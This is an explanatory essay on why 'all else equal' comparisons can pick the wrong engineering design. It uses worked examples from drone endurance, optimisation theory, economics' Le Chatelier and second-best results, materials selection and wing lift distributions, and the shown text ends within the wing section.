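# When comparing engineered designs "all else equal" gives the wrong answer

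## What an all-else-equal comparison of two designs tells you

In an all-else-equal comparison of two designs, an engineer changes one feature of an existing design, keeps everything else the same and measures the result. The method is standard in engineering and experimental science because any difference in the result comes from the one change. But the result can mislead people who use it to decide which of two designs to build. The rest of the existing design usually suits the feature it already has, and a new feature may need changes to other parts of the design before it helps.

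A *design variable* is anything the designer can set, such as the thickness of a panel or the mass of a battery. A *constraint* is a limit that every acceptable design must respect, such as a maximum weight. A *budget* is a total that competing designs share, such as money, mass or computation. The *baseline* is the existing design or reference condition against which a change is measured. *Tuning* means searching for the settings at which a given design works best.

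An *all-else-equal comparison* changes one feature and keeps every other design variable at its old value. A *re-optimised comparison* sets the other variables to the best values for each design, within the same constraints and budget. A *ranking reversal* occurs when a different design wins in each comparison. Reversals usually come from an *interaction*, where the effect of one variable depends on the value of another.

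An all-else-equal comparison tells you the effect of changing one part of a design while keeping the rest. This is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to buy a bigger battery for a drone they already own, because the rotors and motors are staying. A company planning next year's drone can order different rotors to go with a different battery. If it compares batteries with everything else fixed, it may be evaluating a drone it has no intention of making.

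### A hovering drone

A simplified model of a drone hovering in still air has enough in it to show both questions and two ways of confusing them. The drone stays up by pushing air downwards, and its total thrust has to equal its weight $mg$, where $m$ is its total mass and $g$ is gravitational acceleration. Momentum theory, which treats each rotor as a thin disc that speeds up the air passing through it, gives the speed $v$ that the rotors must impart to the air. For a drone with $N$ rotors of radius $r$, in air of density $\rho$, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters*, give it as

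$$v = \sqrt{\frac{mg}{2\rho\pi r^2 N}}$$

The ideal power is thrust times this speed. Real rotors need more, so the formula divides by an efficiency $\eta$, the "figure of merit":

$$P = \frac{mg\,v}{\eta} = \frac{(mg)^{3/2}}{\eta\, r\sqrt{2\rho\pi N}}$$

Required power grows with mass to the exponent 1.5 because a heavier drone has to push harder and also push the air faster. Wider rotors save power because they move more air more slowly. *Towards Long-endurance Flight* (2017), which describes a petrol-engined quadrotor, gives the same result in terms of area: for a given lift, power is inversely proportional to the square root of total rotor area. With a fixed number of rotors, power is therefore inversely proportional to radius.

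Now let the battery's energy be proportional to its mass $m_b$, and let $m_0$ be the mass of everything else. Endurance $T$ is energy divided by power, so

$$T \propto \frac{m_b\, r}{(m_0 + m_b)^{3/2}}$$

Suppose that $m_0$ is 1 kg and the existing design carries a 2 kg battery. If we set the original radius to 1, the drone's endurance is $2/3^{1.5} = 0.385$ in arbitrary units. An engineer swaps in a 4 kg battery, which stores twice the energy, and changes nothing else. Endurance falls by about 7%, to $4/5^{1.5} = 0.358$.

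A colleague objects that nobody would fly a 5 kg drone on rotors chosen for a 3 kg one. She fits the 5 kg drone with rotors 25% wider, which add 0.2 kg, and gets $4 \times 1.25/5.2^{1.5} = 0.422$, about 10% better than the original design. But the design with the 2 kg battery can have the wider rotors too. It then reaches $2 \times 1.25/3.2^{1.5} = 0.437$, about 13% better than the original, so the smaller battery is still better when both designs have the wider rotors.

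| Battery | Rotors | Total mass | Endurance (existing design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | original | 3.0 kg | 100 |
| 4 kg | original | 5.0 kg | 93 |
| 4 kg | 25% wider | 5.2 kg | 110 |
| 2 kg | 25% wider | 3.2 kg | 113 |
| 2.4 kg | 25% wider | 3.6 kg | 114 |

The engineer's mistake was not re-optimising either design. He tested a 4 kg battery on rotors that suit a lighter drone and treated the result as a finding about drones with 4 kg batteries. His starting point also favoured the existing battery. *Flying batteries* (Jain and Mueller, 2019) shows that hover time for a given vehicle peaks when the battery makes up two-thirds of the total mass. Adding 1% to total mass raises the power demand by 1.5%, so extra battery increases hover time only if it adds more than 1.5% to the energy on board, which stops being true once the battery is two-thirds of the drone. If everything else weighs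 1 kg, the peak is at exactly 2 kg of battery. The existing drone was already at that peak, so any other battery, larger or smaller, would have shortened its hover time on those rotors.

The colleague re-optimised only the design she favoured. I think this is a worse mistake than comparing the designs with all else equal, because it looks like a way to fix that comparison.

Her 10% gain is real, but all of it came from the wider rotors. With those rotors, increasing the battery from 2 kg to 4 kg still reduces endurance by about 3.5%. People who propose a new design easily make this mistake because they put their effort into the proposal and don't try to improve the baseline.

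The comparison with both sets of wide rotors is also slightly incomplete. The new rotors bring the mass of everything but the battery to 1.2 kg. The best battery for that mass is 2.4 kg, which gains a little under 1% over the 2 kg battery, so a company free to choose any battery would build neither of the two drones the engineer and his colleague were arguing about.

In this example the engineer picked the right battery for a bad reason, but the ranking could reverse if the wider rotors were heavier. If they added 0.5 kg, the 2 kg design would do slightly worse with them (99 on the scale of the table), so its designer would keep the original rotors and stay at 100. The 4 kg design would still gain from them and reach just under 101. With each battery on the better of the two rotor sets, the 4 kg design would narrowly win, although it lost by 7% when only the battery changed. This reversal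 happens only if the rotors add between about 0.4 and 0.53 kg. The all-else-equal result can therefore be wrong about which drone to build, and the 7% figure alone isn't enough to tell whether it is.

The reversal depends on both the wider radius and the added mass. The wider radius alone would give either drone 25% more endurance. At any given radius, the extra 0.5 kg raises the 3 kg drone's power demand by 26%, which cancels that gain, but raises the 5 kg drone's by only 15%. So the wider rotors improve endurance only on the heavier drone.

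### What the simple model leaves out

Margins of a few per cent are small compared with the model's errors. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza put the figure of merit of typical propellers between 0.5 and 0.7, and going from one end of that range to the other would have a much larger effect than any difference in the table. *Reducing the Power Required for Multi-UAV Tethered Payload Transportation* (2026), on groups of drones that carry a shared load on cables, starts from the same ideal formula and then corrects it for rotor losses, drag and powertrain efficiency.

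The motor matters most in this example because the model assumes that wider rotors work as well as the old ones with any motor. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza measured 44 combinations of motor and propeller on a test stand. Pairings that followed the manufacturers' recommendations reached 70–85% efficiency over a wide range of conditions. When the propeller was too large for its motor, efficiency dropped sharply at higher speeds, and the motor got very hot and failed to reach the commanded speed. An engineer who fits wider rotors but keeps the old motors may therefore repeat the original mistake with the motors. The wider rotors need new motors, whose mass changes which battery is best again.

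There are also reasons not to build the drone with the longest endurance. Jain and Mueller note that the structure is difficult to design when the battery is two-thirds of the drone's mass, and that such a large battery may raise safety concerns. Their own quadcopter, listed at 820 g, carried a 190 g battery. A 3.5 kg limit on take-off mass would rule out both versions of the 4 kg design, whatever their flight times.

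Jain and Mueller's experiment shows how much a result can depend on the variables that a formula holds constant. Their curve gives the longest hover for a vehicle that carries its whole battery from take-off to landing. In the experiment, a small second quadcopter flew up with a charged battery, docked on the main one, powered it until the charge ran out and then left, and another took its place. The main quadcopter hovered for 57 minutes, against 12 on its own, and they put the gain at 2.2 times the theoretical limit for that multirotor. The limit was correct for a vehicle that carries its whole battery, but a designer could exceed it by replacing the battery in the air.

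An all-else-equal result is useful when it states what was held fixed. *Mass Scaling Laws for Energy-Optimal Horizontal Multirotor Flight* (2026) does this well. It finds that the minimum energy a multirotor uses per unit of distance is proportional to its mass, and it limits the claim to changes of payload on a vehicle whose airframe geometry, aerodynamic characteristics and rotors stay the same. An operator loading parcels can use that directly, and a designer choosing an airframe can see that the result doesn't cover that choice.

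### What "other things being equal" claims

Philosophers and economists call the underlying idea *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things being equal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) traces its use in economics to Petrus Olivi in 1295 and credits Alfred Marshall with popularising it in the late nineteenth century. Marshall's economist studies a complex question one bit at a time, puts the inconvenient causes "in a pound called Caeteris Paribus", and then combines the partial solutions. The engineer with the 4 kg battery studied one bit of the question this way but did not combine it with the rest.

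The philosopher Gerhard Schurz defines the clause more exactly. In what he calls a *comparative* ceteris paribus law, raising one variable, $X$, raises (or lowers) another, $Y$, provided that all the variables $X$ does not causally influence keep their values. This proviso does not hold everything else fixed. Total mass can change, because a heavier battery makes the whole drone heavier. Keeping it constant would mean taking 2 kg out of the rest of the drone, which weighs only 1 kg. The battery does not affect the rotor radius, so the clause holds the radius fixed, and the statement that a 4 kg battery shortens the flight, other things being equal, is true.

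Bigger batteries shorten the flight only on drones with a light airframe, though. If everything except the battery weighs more than about 1.4 kg, going from a 2 kg battery to a 4 kg one lengthens the flight, whatever the rotors. Schurz proved that an all-else-equal law holds without restriction only where the causes do not interact, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually do interact in moderately complex systems.

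The restriction would still apply to a better experiment. Suppose the company takes a thousand of its existing drones, picks half at random and gives those the larger battery. Random assignment balances all the other variables between the two groups, including ones nobody has thought of, so the test gives strong evidence about the battery's effect. But strictly, that evidence is about the population the sample came from, in which every drone has the old rotors.

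### Which facts to keep

Choosing a design means asking what would happen if something were different, and it is hard to say which facts that supposition leaves in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) sets out the difficulty as Nelson Goodman posed it in 1947. It seems true that an unstruck match would have lit if someone had struck it. This judgment keeps some facts, such as that the match was dry and that there was oxygen in the room, and drops others, such as that the match did not light. Logic alone does not determine which facts to keep, because a match can be struck and fail to light without contradiction. Goodman suggested keeping the facts that are "cotenable" with the striking. The natural definition of cotenable facts is those that would still hold if someone had struck the match, but this is circular because it relies on another claim of the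 kind it was supposed to explain.

Goodman also noticed that adding a condition can turn a true claim into a false one. If someone had struck the match, it would have lit, but if they had struck it in a room without oxygen, it would not have. The same applies to the drone. With a 4 kg battery, it would hover for less time than it does now, but with a 4 kg battery and wider rotors, it would hover for longer. Both claims are true, so two engineers who each defend one of them are supposing different changes to the drone and don't disagree about the facts.

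Many philosophers think context settles which facts to hold fixed when we imagine a change. W. V. Quine gives the example of whether Caesar, had he been in charge during the Korean War, would have used the atom bomb or catapults. Someone discussing his brutality will say the bomb, while someone discussing his choice of weapons may say catapults. The catapult answer moves Caesar to a new war with his old equipment, much like putting the 4 kg battery on the original rotors. The bomb answer assumes he re-optimises, choosing from the weapons available in the new war.

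Later theories make the choice more explicit without removing it. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker proposed, roughly, that "if A were true, B would be true" holds when, of the possible situations where A is true, B is true in those closest to the actual one. Read naively, "closest" favours the old rotors, since a drone with one altered part resembles the existing drone more than a drone with two does. In interventionist theories, which grew out of work on causal models, you draw a diagram of what depends on what, set the variable of interest to its new value, cut the arrows leading into it, and update everything downstream. If the diagram covers only the physics, a heavier battery changes the total mass and the power but not the rotors. If it also includes the designers, who pick rotors to suit the weight, the rotor radius is downstream of the battery and changes too. Someone still has to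 decide whether to include the designers, which is right for the company but not for the owner of a finished drone.

### Kagan and the additive assumption

Moral philosophers have had a similar dispute. They often argue that a factor matters morally by describing two cases that differ only in that factor and pointing out that the cases call for different verdicts. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, called these "contrast arguments". He challenged an assumption behind them, that a factor contributes the same amount in every context, so that its effect in one well-matched pair of cases shows its effect everywhere.

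*The Significance of Value Additivity* defines additivity as the requirement that the value of a whole equal the sum of the values of its parts, and gives everyday counterexamples. A team of mediocre footballers who coordinate well may beat a team of brilliant individualists. A knife and fork are very useful together but much less useful separately. Someone who tested the fork by adding it to a table without a knife would correctly measure its effect there but undervalue it.

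In the original version of the drone example, the wider rotors add 0.2 kg. Tested one at a time on the existing design, the larger battery lowers the score by 7% and the wider rotors raise it by 13%. An engineer who adds these effects expects the drone with both changes to score 106. It actually scores 110, because the wider rotors improve the 4 kg design by 18%, compared with 13% for the 2 kg design.

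## How a ranking reverses when the other variables can change

In the drone example, the wider rotors helped the heavy drone more than the light one. An interaction like this can change only the size of a gain, or it can change which design wins. We can tell the two cases apart with a little algebra.

Let $f_A(x)$ and $f_B(x)$ be the performance of designs A and B, where $x$ is the settings of all the other design variables and higher is better. An all-else-equal comparison measures the gap at one value of $x$, $D(x) = f_B(x) - f_A(x)$. A re-optimised comparison measures the gap between the designs' best performances, $D^* = \max f_B - \max f_A$, where each maximum is over every $x$ that the constraints and budget allow for that design.

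Call the amount that A could still gain from tuning its *headroom*, $h_A(x) = \max f_A - f_A(x)$, and define $h_B(x)$ in the same way. A design has no headroom at its best settings, and it can never have less than none. Rearranging the definitions gives

$$D^* = D(x) + h_B(x) - h_A(x)$$

The ranking reverses when the design that loses at $x$ has enough extra headroom to make up the gap.

### Why a win can settle the matter when a loss cannot

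Suppose $x$ is A's optimum, as is roughly true when A is a mature product that engineers have tuned for years, and suppose the constraints allow B to use $x$. Then $h_A(x) = 0$ and $h_B(x) \geq 0$, so $D^* \geq D(x)$. If B wins at $x$, it also wins the re-optimised comparison by at least as much, because A is already at its best and tuning B cannot make it worse.

A loss for B at $x$, however, doesn't establish which design is better, because measuring B at only one setting doesn't reveal how much headroom it has. If B loses by 7 points, A is still the better design if B has 3 points of headroom, but B is better if it has 10.

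The proof fails if either assumption does. If B breaks a weight limit at $x$, its score there isn't the score of an acceptable design. And $x$ has to be A's actual optimum, not just the point where A's engineers stopped. If A could still improve by 5 points, optimizing it fully could erase a 4-point win for B.

When $x$ is optimal for neither design, each design's headroom (how much it would gain from its own best settings) is unknown, so the gap at $x$ doesn't show which design is better at its best. For example, suppose A scores 50 and B scores 60 on settings borrowed from a third design. If A can reach 90 with its own settings and B only 70, B's 10-point lead becomes a 20-point deficit.

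The same argument works from the other side. At B's optimum, B has no headroom, so the gap there is the largest advantage that B could have in a re-optimised comparison. Writing $x_A$ and $x_B$ for the two optima, and assuming that both designs can use both settings,

$$D(x_A) \leq D^* \leq D(x_B)$$

An all-else-equal test favours the design whose optimal settings it uses. If someone tunes a new design, tests the old one on the same settings and reports a 15-point win, then 15 points is an upper limit on the new design's advantage. The true advantage could be 6 points, or the old design could be better.

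### Small changes and large ones

Many features come in degrees, and the size of the change matters a lot. Let $t$ be the amount of the feature, let $J(x,t)$ be the score, and let $V(t)$ be the best score available at each $t$ when the designer can choose $x$ freely. By the chain rule, the slope of $V$ has two parts:

$$V'(t) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial x}\frac{dx^*}{dt}$$

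Here $x^*$ is the best $x$ for the current $t$. The first part is the direct effect of the feature with $x$ fixed, and the second is the effect of adjusting $x$. But at an optimum $\partial J/\partial x = 0$, because otherwise the designer could improve the score by moving $x$. Small changes in $x$ near the optimum therefore hardly change the score. The second part is zero, so the slope is the same whether or not $x$ adjusts. This result is the *envelope theorem*.

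Take the score

$$J(x,t) = 2tx - x^2 - t$$

The feature lowers the score by $t$, moving the other variable, $x$, away from zero lowers it by $x^2$, and the two together raise it by $2tx$. The baseline has $t = 0$ and $x = 0$, which is the best $x$ for that $t$, and it scores 0. With $x$ fixed at 0, adding the feature gives a score of $-t$. If the designer re-optimises $x$, the best choice is $x = t$, which scores $t^2 - t$.

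| $t$ | Score with $x$ fixed at 0 | Score with $x$ re-optimised | Gain from re-optimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | +6 | 9 |

At $t = 0.5$, an engineer would reject the feature on either comparison. At $t = 3$, the engineer would still reject it with all else equal, but would accept it if the other variables could be re-optimised. The direct loss grows in proportion to $t$, while the gain from re-optimising grows with its square, so the gain exceeds the loss once $t$ passes 1.

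For other smooth scores with a well-defined peak, the gain from re-optimising after a small change $\Delta t$ is approximately

$$\frac{(\partial^2 J/\partial x\,\partial t)^2}{2\,|\partial^2 J/\partial x^2|}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The numerator measures the interaction between $x$ and $t$. The denominator measures how sharply the score drops when $x$ moves away from its best value. A reversal therefore comes sooner when the interaction is strong and the score drops only gradually as $x$ moves, and with no interaction the gain is zero.

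So an all-else-equal test of a small change to a well-tuned design usually shows correctly whether the change helps or hurts. It can still fail if the direct effect is close to zero, because even a tiny gain from re-optimising could then reverse the result. The argument also applies only if the baseline is at its optimum and the variables can change by small amounts, which excludes a choice between two engines.

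Re-optimising $x$ doesn't help a team that tries only small changes to $t$. If the team raises $t$ from 0 a little at a time, finds the best $x$ after each step and stops when the score falls, it will stop after the first step, because $t^2 - t$ falls until $t = 0.5$ and doesn't return to zero until $t = 1$. Its measurements would all be correct, but to find the design at $t = 3$ it would have to try a design far from its current one.

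### Two changes that only work together

A reversal doesn't require smooth curves or calculus. Suppose a design scores as follows with each combination of two possible changes:

| | Without the second change | With the second change |
|---|---|---|
| Without the first change | 100 | 97 |
| With the first change | 95 | 110 |

Someone who tests each change on its own finds that the first lowers the score by 5 points and the second by 3, and rejects both. Adding the two losses gives a predicted score of 92 for the pair. The pair scores 110, so the interaction is worth 18 points. A factorial test, which also tests the changes together, would have found this.

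The interaction changes the decision only if it adds more than 8 points, because the two changes lose a total of 8 points when tested separately. With an interaction of 7 points, the pair would score 99, and the engineer who tested the changes one at a time would have kept the right design.

Suppose a rival company already sells the 110-point design. Its engineers test removing each change, find that the score drops to 97 or 95, and keep both changes. Each company has now tested every single change to its own product and found no improvement. Testing changes one at a time therefore tends to leave a company with the design it started with, even when, as here, another design is 10 points better.

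Economists call this pattern complementarity. *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle* (Dekel, Quah and Sinander, 2022) uses a standard formal version called *supermodularity*, in which raising some variables adds at least as much when the others are high as when they are low. The table meets this condition because the first change is worth −5 points without the second and +13 with it. The opposite pattern also causes mistakes. Two fixes for the same fault might score 104 and 103 separately but 98 together, because the second fix adds its own drawbacks and has nothing left to repair.

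### What a derivative holds constant

Physicists deal with this problem by writing down what they hold constant. A partial derivative is the rate at which one quantity changes with another while certain others stay constant, and it has no definite value until someone specifies which ones.

Heat capacity, the heat needed to warm something by one degree, is the usual example. Warming helium in a rigid container, where its volume can't change, takes about 12.5 joules per mole for each degree. Warming it under a freely moving piston, where its pressure can't change, takes about 20.8 joules, because the gas expands and some of the heat goes into pushing the piston up. Both are correct heat capacities for helium, and an engineer needs the first for a sealed tank and the second for a gas that can expand.

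The sign of an effect, as well as its size, can depend on what is held constant. Suppose a design's score is $x + 2y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the pounds spent on two parts. Another pound on the first part raises the score by 1 if spending on the second part is fixed. If the total budget is fixed, that pound has to come out of the second part, so the score falls by 1. The score has no interaction between $x$ and $y$, and only the budget links them.

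### The Le Chatelier principle

The economist Paul Samuelson based a theorem about optimisation on a related idea from physics. The French scientist Henry Le Chatelier had proposed that a system in equilibrium adjusts to resist a disturbance, but Samuelson found the textbook statements of this too vague to use. His Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), gives a precise version using a balloon. When the balloon is squeezed, it shrinks less if it is insulated than if the gas can return to room temperature, because the insulated gas warms up and pushes back harder. For air, a 1% rise in pressure reduces the volume by about 0.7% with insulation and by about 1% without it.

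His economic version concerns a firm that maximises profit using labour and land. If wages rise, the firm cuts labour, and it cuts at least as much when it can also change the amount of land as when its land is fixed. Fixing the other variables therefore tends to make a response look smaller than it will eventually be.

Samuelson notes that this holds whether the two inputs are complements or substitutes, and leaves the intuition as an exercise. Suppose the wage rise leads the firm to cut labour by 1 unit while land is fixed, and then land is allowed to change. If labour and land are complements, the firm uses less land, say half a unit less, which leads it to cut another quarter of a unit of labour. If they are substitutes, it uses half a unit more land, which replaces another quarter of a unit of labour. In both cases the adjustments continue in the same proportion, and the total cut in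 labour converges to 1.33 units.

The envelope argument proves that, at the original wage, the firm's demand for labour responds at least as strongly to a wage change when land is free to vary as when it is fixed. Two curves show the firm's maximum profit at each wage, one with land fixed and one with land free to vary. They touch at the original wage, where the fixed amount of land is already the best amount, and elsewhere the free-land curve is at least as high. The free-land curve must therefore bend upwards at least as sharply where they touch. The slope of each curve is minus the amount of labour the firm hires, so a sharper bend means a stronger response of labour to the wage.

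This version requires a firm that starts at its optimum and a smooth, strongly concave revenue function, which roughly means that each input has diminishing returns and there is a single peak. Because the result is about derivatives, it applies only to small changes. Milgrom and Roberts (1996), in *The LeChatelier Principle*, extended it to large price changes and to many non-concave problems.

Dekel and colleagues allow the other variables to be costly to change, whereas Milgrom and Roberts treated each one as either free to change or fixed. Their result requires three conditions. The design variables must be complements in a weak sense, meaning that if raising some of them helps when the others are low, it still helps when the others are high. The outside change must push in a consistent direction, so that a higher setting that was better before the change is still better after it. And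 a smaller adjustment must never cost more than a larger one in the same direction. Under these conditions, there is an optimal short-run choice between the old optimum and the new one.

The third condition fails easily in engineering, where parts come in standard sizes. In a counterexample from the same paper, the ideal value of a variable moves from 0 to 2, but the smallest upward step available in the short run is 3. The best short-run choice is 3, which misses the ideal by 1, while staying at 0 misses it by 2. Later, when any value is available, the designer moves down to 2. The short-run response was larger than the long-run one, so a measured short-run response is not always a lower limit.

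The principle also concerns only how far a designer moves a variable, not which design is better. Someone who knows that a firm will eventually cut more labour still has to calculate its profit to find out whether the firm should have chosen a different business.

### The theory of the second best

So far the other variables have been free to change, at least eventually. Sometimes one of them is permanently fixed, and advice that suits the ideal design may no longer apply. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when one of the conditions for an optimum cannot be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best choice. They called this result the *general theory of second best*.

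The two-by-two table contains a simple case of this. The ideal design has both changes and scores 110. If the second change becomes unavailable, a designer who stays as close to the ideal as possible makes only the first change and gets 95, but the original design scores 100.

Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem covers problems where the variables change smoothly and where getting close to the ideal seems much safer. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, describes their model as a set of continuous variables, an objective $F$ to maximise and a constraint $G = 0$ that limits which combinations are possible. At an ordinary smooth optimum, every pair of variables satisfies

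$$\frac{\partial F/\partial x_i}{\partial F/\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial G/\partial x_i}{\partial G/\partial x_j}$$

The left side is the rate at which the designer is willing to swap one variable for the other, and the right side is the rate at which the constraint permits the swap. If something forces these two rates to differ for one pair of variables, then in general the best design still available has unequal rates for the other pairs too.

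Lipsey's own example was about trade. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, describes a small country that makes good X and imports Y and Z. If the country could remove both tariffs, it should. But suppose the tariff on Z has to stay, so that people buy too much X and too little Z. The best tariff on Y then depends on how people use it:

- If people use Y together with X, the tariff on Y should be even higher than the one on Z, because it discourages them from buying X.
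- If Y is a substitute for both X and Z, the tariff should be above zero but below the one on Z.
- If people use Y together with Z, the country should subsidise Y, because this encourages them to buy Z.

A zero tariff on Y, which is right when Z has no tariff either, is wrong in all three cases.

The 1956 article contained errors in its proofs. According to Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, both economists later reprinted a corrected version from 1973. The result still holds, but people often apply it more widely than its conditions allow.

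The main condition for a reversal is that the variables affect one another. Schwarz explains in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that the old rules remain correct for the other variables if both the objective and the constraint are *separable*, meaning roughly that they split into parts that don't interact. Lipsey accepts this exception but knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases in real economies. Engineers may find more, because they can design parts to work independently.

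Wiens stresses that the theorem also applies only to certain kinds of obstacle. If a designer's budget simply shrinks, the best amounts change, but the designer still finds them by matching the same rates. Schwarz notes that the best achievable design may keep some of the ideal design's values. Because the theorem is about rates rather than values, it doesn't show that a designer should abandon every feature of the ideal.

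Economists disagree about what to do when nobody can calculate the second-best design. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that following the first-best rules one at a time is then the best policy under quite general conditions. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, rejects this because the effect of any one change depends on its context. He would still make improvements one at a time, but judge each by evidence about the particular case. He doubts that anyone can calculate the best policy for a whole economy, which has too many distortions to model. A drone designer has far fewer variables and can build prototypes, so they can often calculate the best design around a part that can't change.

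## Choosing what to hold fixed: materials, wings and fuel

A designer has to decide which parts of a design can't change before working out the best design around them. When engineers chose metals, shaped wings and picked fuel for cars, the best option each time depended on what they held fixed.

### Steel and aluminium

Engineers measure a material's resistance to stretching by its *Young's modulus*, $E$, which is about 210 gigapascals for steel and 70 for aluminium. Steel's density is roughly 7,850 kg per cubic metre, and aluminium's is 2,700. So aluminium has about a third of steel's stiffness and about a third of its density.

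Suppose an engineer replaces a steel shelf with an aluminium one of the same length, width and thickness. The new shelf weighs 0.34 times as much, but it is a third as stiff, so it sags three times as far under the same load. If the steel shelf was only just stiff enough, the aluminium one sags too far, and the engineer may conclude that steel is the better material for shelves.

But the owner of the shelf needs it to cross a gap and carry a load without sagging too far, and doesn't care how thick it is. In LibreTexts' *Young's Modulus Density Selection Map*, the application likewise fixes a panel's length, width and load, while the thickness is "not of direct interest", so a thick panel of a light material may do as well as a thin panel of a dense one.

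The Cambridge engineer Michael Ashby built a general method on this idea. The designer writes equations for the part's mass and required stiffness, then uses the stiffness equation to eliminate the free dimension. The mass then equals quantities that the user sets, multiplied by a group of material properties. Ashby's textbook, *Materials Selection in Mechanical Design*, calls this group a *material index*.

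The simplest case is a tie rod, which carries a pull along its length. A rod of length $L$, cross-sectional area $A$ and density $\rho$ has mass $AL\rho$ and stiffness $S = EA/L$. To reach the required stiffness, its area has to be $SL/E$, so its mass is

$$m = SL^2\,\frac{\rho}{E}$$

The user sets $S$ and $L$, so the lightest rod comes from the material with the highest $E/\rho$.

For a part that bends, the stiffness is $S = CEI/L^3$. The constant $C$ depends on how the part is supported and loaded, and $I$ is the *second moment of area*, which is larger when more of the material lies far from the middle of the cross-section. A panel of width $b$ and thickness $h$ has $I = bh^3/12$, and a square beam with sides of length $a$ has $I = a^4/12$. Eliminating $h$, as lecture slides from TU Delft do, and eliminating $a$ in the same way, gives

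$$m_{\text{panel}} = \left(\frac{12Sb^2}{C}\right)^{1/3} L^2\,\frac{\rho}{E^{1/3}} \qquad m_{\text{beam}} = \left(\frac{12SL^5}{C}\right)^{1/2} \frac{\rho}{E^{1/2}}$$

Putting in the values for the two metals gives the weight of an aluminium part that is as stiff as the steel one.

| Part | Free dimension | Index to maximise | Aluminium mass ÷ steel mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie rod | cross-sectional area | $E/\rho$ | 1.03 |
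| Square beam | side | $E^{1/2}/\rho$ | 0.60 |
| Flat panel | thickness | $E^{1/3}/\rho$ | 0.50 |
| Beam of fixed height | width | $E/\rho$ | 1.03 |

A rod's stiffness is proportional to its area, so an aluminium rod needs three times the area to match a steel one, which cancels the weight saved by its lower density. A panel's stiffness grows with the cube of its thickness, so an aluminium panel only has to be 1.44 times as thick as a steel one, and it weighs half as much.

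The last row of the table is for a beam that has to fit under a ceiling, so only its width can change. DoITPoMS, a set of teaching pages on materials science, gives the same index for this kind of beam as for a rod. Doubling a beam's width only doubles its stiffness, so the aluminium beam has to be three times as wide as the steel one and ends up slightly heavier. The low beam does the same job as the square beam, so the height limit alone removes aluminium's 40% saving.

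Balsa wood is the best material on the DoITPoMS chart by the square-beam index. If balsa has a modulus of 4 gigapascals and a density of 150 kg per cubic metre (balsa varies a lot), a balsa beam as stiff as a steel one weighs about a seventh as much. It is also 2.7 times as wide and 2.7 times as deep, so it is only an option where there is room for it.

The ranking also depends on what the designer wants to minimise. To minimise the cost of the metal instead of its weight, the designer must multiply the density in each index by the price per kilogram. The aluminium panel is then cheaper only if aluminium costs less than about twice the price of steel per kilogram.

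### A composite part in a metal shape

Carbon-fibre composites gain even more from a change of shape, because they are much stiffer along the fibres than across them. A composite with all its fibres running one way has roughly twice aluminium's stiffness in that direction and 60% of its density. If a manufacturer replaces an aluminium tie rod with a composite one of the same diameter, the new rod weighs 40% less and is twice as stiff as it needs to be. Halving the cross-sectional area restores the original stiffness and increases the weight saving to 70%.

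Copying the metal part can also lead to the wrong fibre directions. Aluminium is equally stiff in every direction, and a manufacturer may imitate this by laying equal numbers of fibres in several directions. The material then keeps only about 40% of its stiffness along the rod. The rod has to be thicker than the aluminium one to match its stiffness, and the weight saving drops to about 25%. Engineers call parts like this "black aluminium". Some parts carry loads from several directions and need fibres to match, but a tie rod carries load only along its length.

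Designers can also make a panel lighter by changing its cross-section. Bending stretches one face and squeezes the other, while the material in the middle adds little stiffness. A designer can remove half the material and split the rest into two thin skins separated by a light core. If the core is stiff enough to hold the skins in place, a panel only about 5% thicker than the solid one is just as stiff. Ashby's panel index doesn't account for this option because it holds the shape of the cross-section fixed by comparing only solid panels.

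The calculation for the two skins applies to aluminium as well as carbon fibre. Someone who compares a composite sandwich panel with a solid aluminium one has re-optimised only the new design, as the drone designer did when she put wider rotors only on the drone with the bigger battery. Part of the composite panel's advantage comes from the sandwich structure rather than the material.

### Elliptical and bell-shaped wings

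A wing produces lift by pushing air downwards, and the energy this takes shows up as *induced drag*. Bragado-Aldana, Lone and Riaz (2020), in *On Wings with Non-Elliptic Lift Distributions*, give the standard formula

$$D_i = \frac{2W^2}{\pi \rho V^2 b^2 e}$$

where $W$ is the lift, $\rho$ is now the density of the air, $V$ is the airspeed and $b$ is the wingspan. The *span efficiency factor* $e$ depends on how the lift is spread along the wing. For a flat wing its highest value is 1, which it reaches when a graph of lift against position along the wing is half an ellipse. So for a given lift and span, the elliptical distribution has the least induced drag.

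Ludwig Prandtl, the German engineer whose theory of wings led to this result, pointed out in 1933 that it depends on fixing the span. *On Wings of Minimum Induced Drag* (2024), an English translation of his paper with a commentary, includes his example of an aircraft that has to fit through a particular hangar gate, for which he recommended the elliptical distribution. Without such a limit, a designer can reduce induced drag by making the wing longer, until the weight of the *spar*, the beam inside the wing that resists bending, prevents it from growing further.

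Prandtl wanted to fix the weight of everything except the structure and minimise total drag, but he thought that problem would be very difficult to solve. He instead fixed the lift and the spar weight, and assumed that the spar's weight at each point is proportional to the *bending moment* there, the turning effect of the lift further out along the wing. The best lift distribution was then bell-shaped, with more of the lift near the fuselage and very little at the tips.

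In his model, the bell-shaped distribution cuts the spar weight by a third at the same span because the lift acts closer to the fuselage, but it lowers $e$ to 0.75, which raises induced drag by a third. Increasing the span by 22.5% then multiplies its square by 1.5, which brings the spar back to its original weight and divides the induced drag by 1.5.

| Lift distribution | Span | Spar weight | Induced drag |
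|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptical | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bell-shaped | 100 | 67 | 133 |
| Bell-shaped | 122 | 100 | 89 |
| Elliptical | 122 | 150 | 67 |

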